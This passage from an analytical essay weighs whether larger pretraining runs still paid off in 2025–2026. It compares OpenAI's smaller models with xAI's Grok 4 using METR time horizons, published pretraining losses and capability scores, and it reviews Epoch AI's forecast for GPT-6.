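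*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that GB200 racks suit reinforcement learning better than servers with eight chips, and that xAI and OpenAI probably trained Grok 4 and GPT-5 before they could use the racks this way. The late arrival of these Blackwell racks may therefore have strengthened the case for a small model in 2025, because OpenAI's older servers were particularly slow at post-training a large one.

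### What xAI got for a larger run

xAI did what OpenAI decided against. It put most of its largest cluster into Grok 3 and Grok 4, and according to its launch slide it gave Grok 4 about as much reinforcement learning as pretraining. If the returns to sheer size had been high in 2025, Grok 4 should have been clearly ahead of models trained on much less.

METR's results allow a rough comparison. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long the work takes a person, that a model completes half the time. A discussion under *tdko's shortform* on LessWrong lists the figures for several models of 2025:

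| Model | Released | Time horizon | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 92 minutes | below about 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 80 minutes | 1.5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 113 minutes | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 minutes | below 0.64–2.1 × 10²⁶ |

(The limit for o3 follows from Epoch AI's remark that the model used less than three times GPT-4's computation.) When Grok 4 came out, it had the longest time horizon of the four, about a fifth longer than o3's, but it used at least eight times as much computation as o3. GPT-5 came out a month later with a time horizon about a fifth longer than Grok 4's, and it used less than half as much computation as Grok 4, possibly less than an eighth.

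This outcome supports OpenAI's decision, but not conclusively, because xAI may have been behind in its methods. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that xAI "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result." With better algorithms, the same computation might have produced a much stronger model. Grok 4 also had a great deal of reinforcement learning, so its result is as much evidence about the limits of that method at xAI as about pretraining.

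Epoch AI cites Llama 4 Behemoth as another example. Meta used more computation to train it than most developers had used for the best models of the time, but it did not clearly outperform those models on benchmarks.

### GPT-4.5 against o3

In late 2026 it became possible to compare models from a single company, which makes for a better comparison. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Kaplan responded for Anthropic twelve days later.

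Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate this loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average, over all tokens in a text, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 0.902 corresponds to a typical probability of 40.6% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.876 to 41.6%.

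Kaplan set the losses beside scores on a capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, yet o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a similar but smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

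The scores seem sound, since Epoch AI's index has nearly the same values for o1 and o3, 142.7 and 147.1. At the frontier's pace of 14 points a year, GPT-4.5's 12-point deficit equals about ten months of progress.

The comparison has limits. Reasoning models such as o3 use much more computation for each answer, so some of their advantage comes from running the model longer, not from training. Developers can also shift the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own code, so their absolute figures can't be compared. The figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are comparable because OpenAI measured both on the same data.

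The table also gives some evidence that larger pretraining runs improve models. GPT-4.5, which did not use the new reasoning methods, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. Reinforcement learning produced a larger gain for much less money.

### Had larger pretraining runs stopped paying off?

Some observers thought companies had stopped increasing pretraining because doing so no longer worked. This view spread in late 2024, when news reports described disappointing results inside the leading companies. Early the next year, Caputo (2025) wrote in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that growing evidence suggested the approach "may be hitting a wall". GPT-4.5's cool reception in February 2025 seemed to confirm this view.

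A related claim is that OpenAI tried to train larger models and failed. 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), a Chinese news portal article that mixes reporting with rumor, asserts that OpenAI did not complete a full-scale pretraining run for a new frontier model in the two years after GPT-4o. It says that every model up to GPT-5.5 was built by further training base models from the GPT-4o era, and that OpenAI demoted projects such as Orion, the code name for GPT-4.5, when they fell short.

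OpenAI's loss figures contradict part of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. That fits the claim that OpenAI was building on old foundations. But GPT-5.5's loss was close to GPT-4.5's and well below GPT-4o's. Reinforcement learning can't explain that because OpenAI measured the models before that stage. OpenAI had also finished pretraining GPT-4.5, though it may have been disappointed with the result.

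Whether returns were falling depends on how much computation GPT-4.5 used. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, a drop of 0.08. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 it fell by only 0.034. By Karpathy's rule, each model used ten times as much pretraining computation as the one before, so the second tenfold increase reduced the loss by less than half as much as the first. By Epoch AI's lower estimate, GPT-4.5 used only about three times GPT-4's computation. The drop then works out to 0.07 for each tenfold increase, which would mean returns had hardly fallen.

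OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens starting with GPT-4o, which complicates the comparison. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so uncorrected figures would understate the improvement since GPT-4.

People who rejected the idea that scaling had hit a wall gave two other reasons for the pause. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, wrote that pretraining "isn't dead" but is on hold until the unusually high returns from reasoning training decline. Rohan Pandey, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that companies needed time to build data centers for runs 100 times the size of GPT-4's. Josh You similarly argued that a hundredfold increase in run size every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic, while one every three years requires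 it to grow about fivefold.

The losses from 2026 are the best evidence against the claim that pretraining had reached its limit, and they show that whatever slowed it in 2024 and 2025 was temporary. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models, which fall by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. OpenAI's loss has since fallen below 0.8.

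Larger runs may not explain all of the improvement. Raschka points out that OpenAI plotted loss against time, not training FLOP, so outsiders can't separate the effect of size from that of better data and methods. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text from its own codebase, and a model trained on more code would do better on it at the same size. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI, suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it's possible.

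### The forecast for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more computation to train than GPT-4.5. It expected that scaling up post-training would soon stop taking much less computation than scaling up pretraining. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training computation tenfold every four months. A company that began by using 1% as much computation for post-training as for pretraining would then use equal amounts after eight months, and from there tripling either would take the same amount of additional computation. xAI seems to have reached that point with Grok 4. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI to have many more chips, but warned that shortages of good training data or practice environments could still limit runs.

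The prediction was right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and told reporters that it probably marked the beginning of artificial general intelligence (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Astra took an estimated 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, between 4 and 14 times as much as GPT-4.5, depending on which estimate for the older model is correct. The prediction would hold even if the true figure for Astra were a quarter of the estimate. Lü's description of Astra as OpenAI's largest training project to date also supports the prediction.

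It is less clear that Epoch AI was right about the reason. OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in February 2026, the month it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which Nvidia says it trained entirely on GB200 racks. OpenAI may have returned to larger pretraining because reasoning training had become expensive, because it finally had suitable hardware, or both. Competition may also have influenced the decision again. The article on 凤凰网 repeats a leaker's claim that OpenAI moved computing back to pretraining in late 2025, after realizing that Anthropic was ahead. If that is true, the competition that had pushed OpenAI towards a smaller run in 2025 also contributed to its larger run in 2026.

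The return to large runs was not general, since Anthropic kept most of its 2026 models at or below 10²⁶ FLOP.
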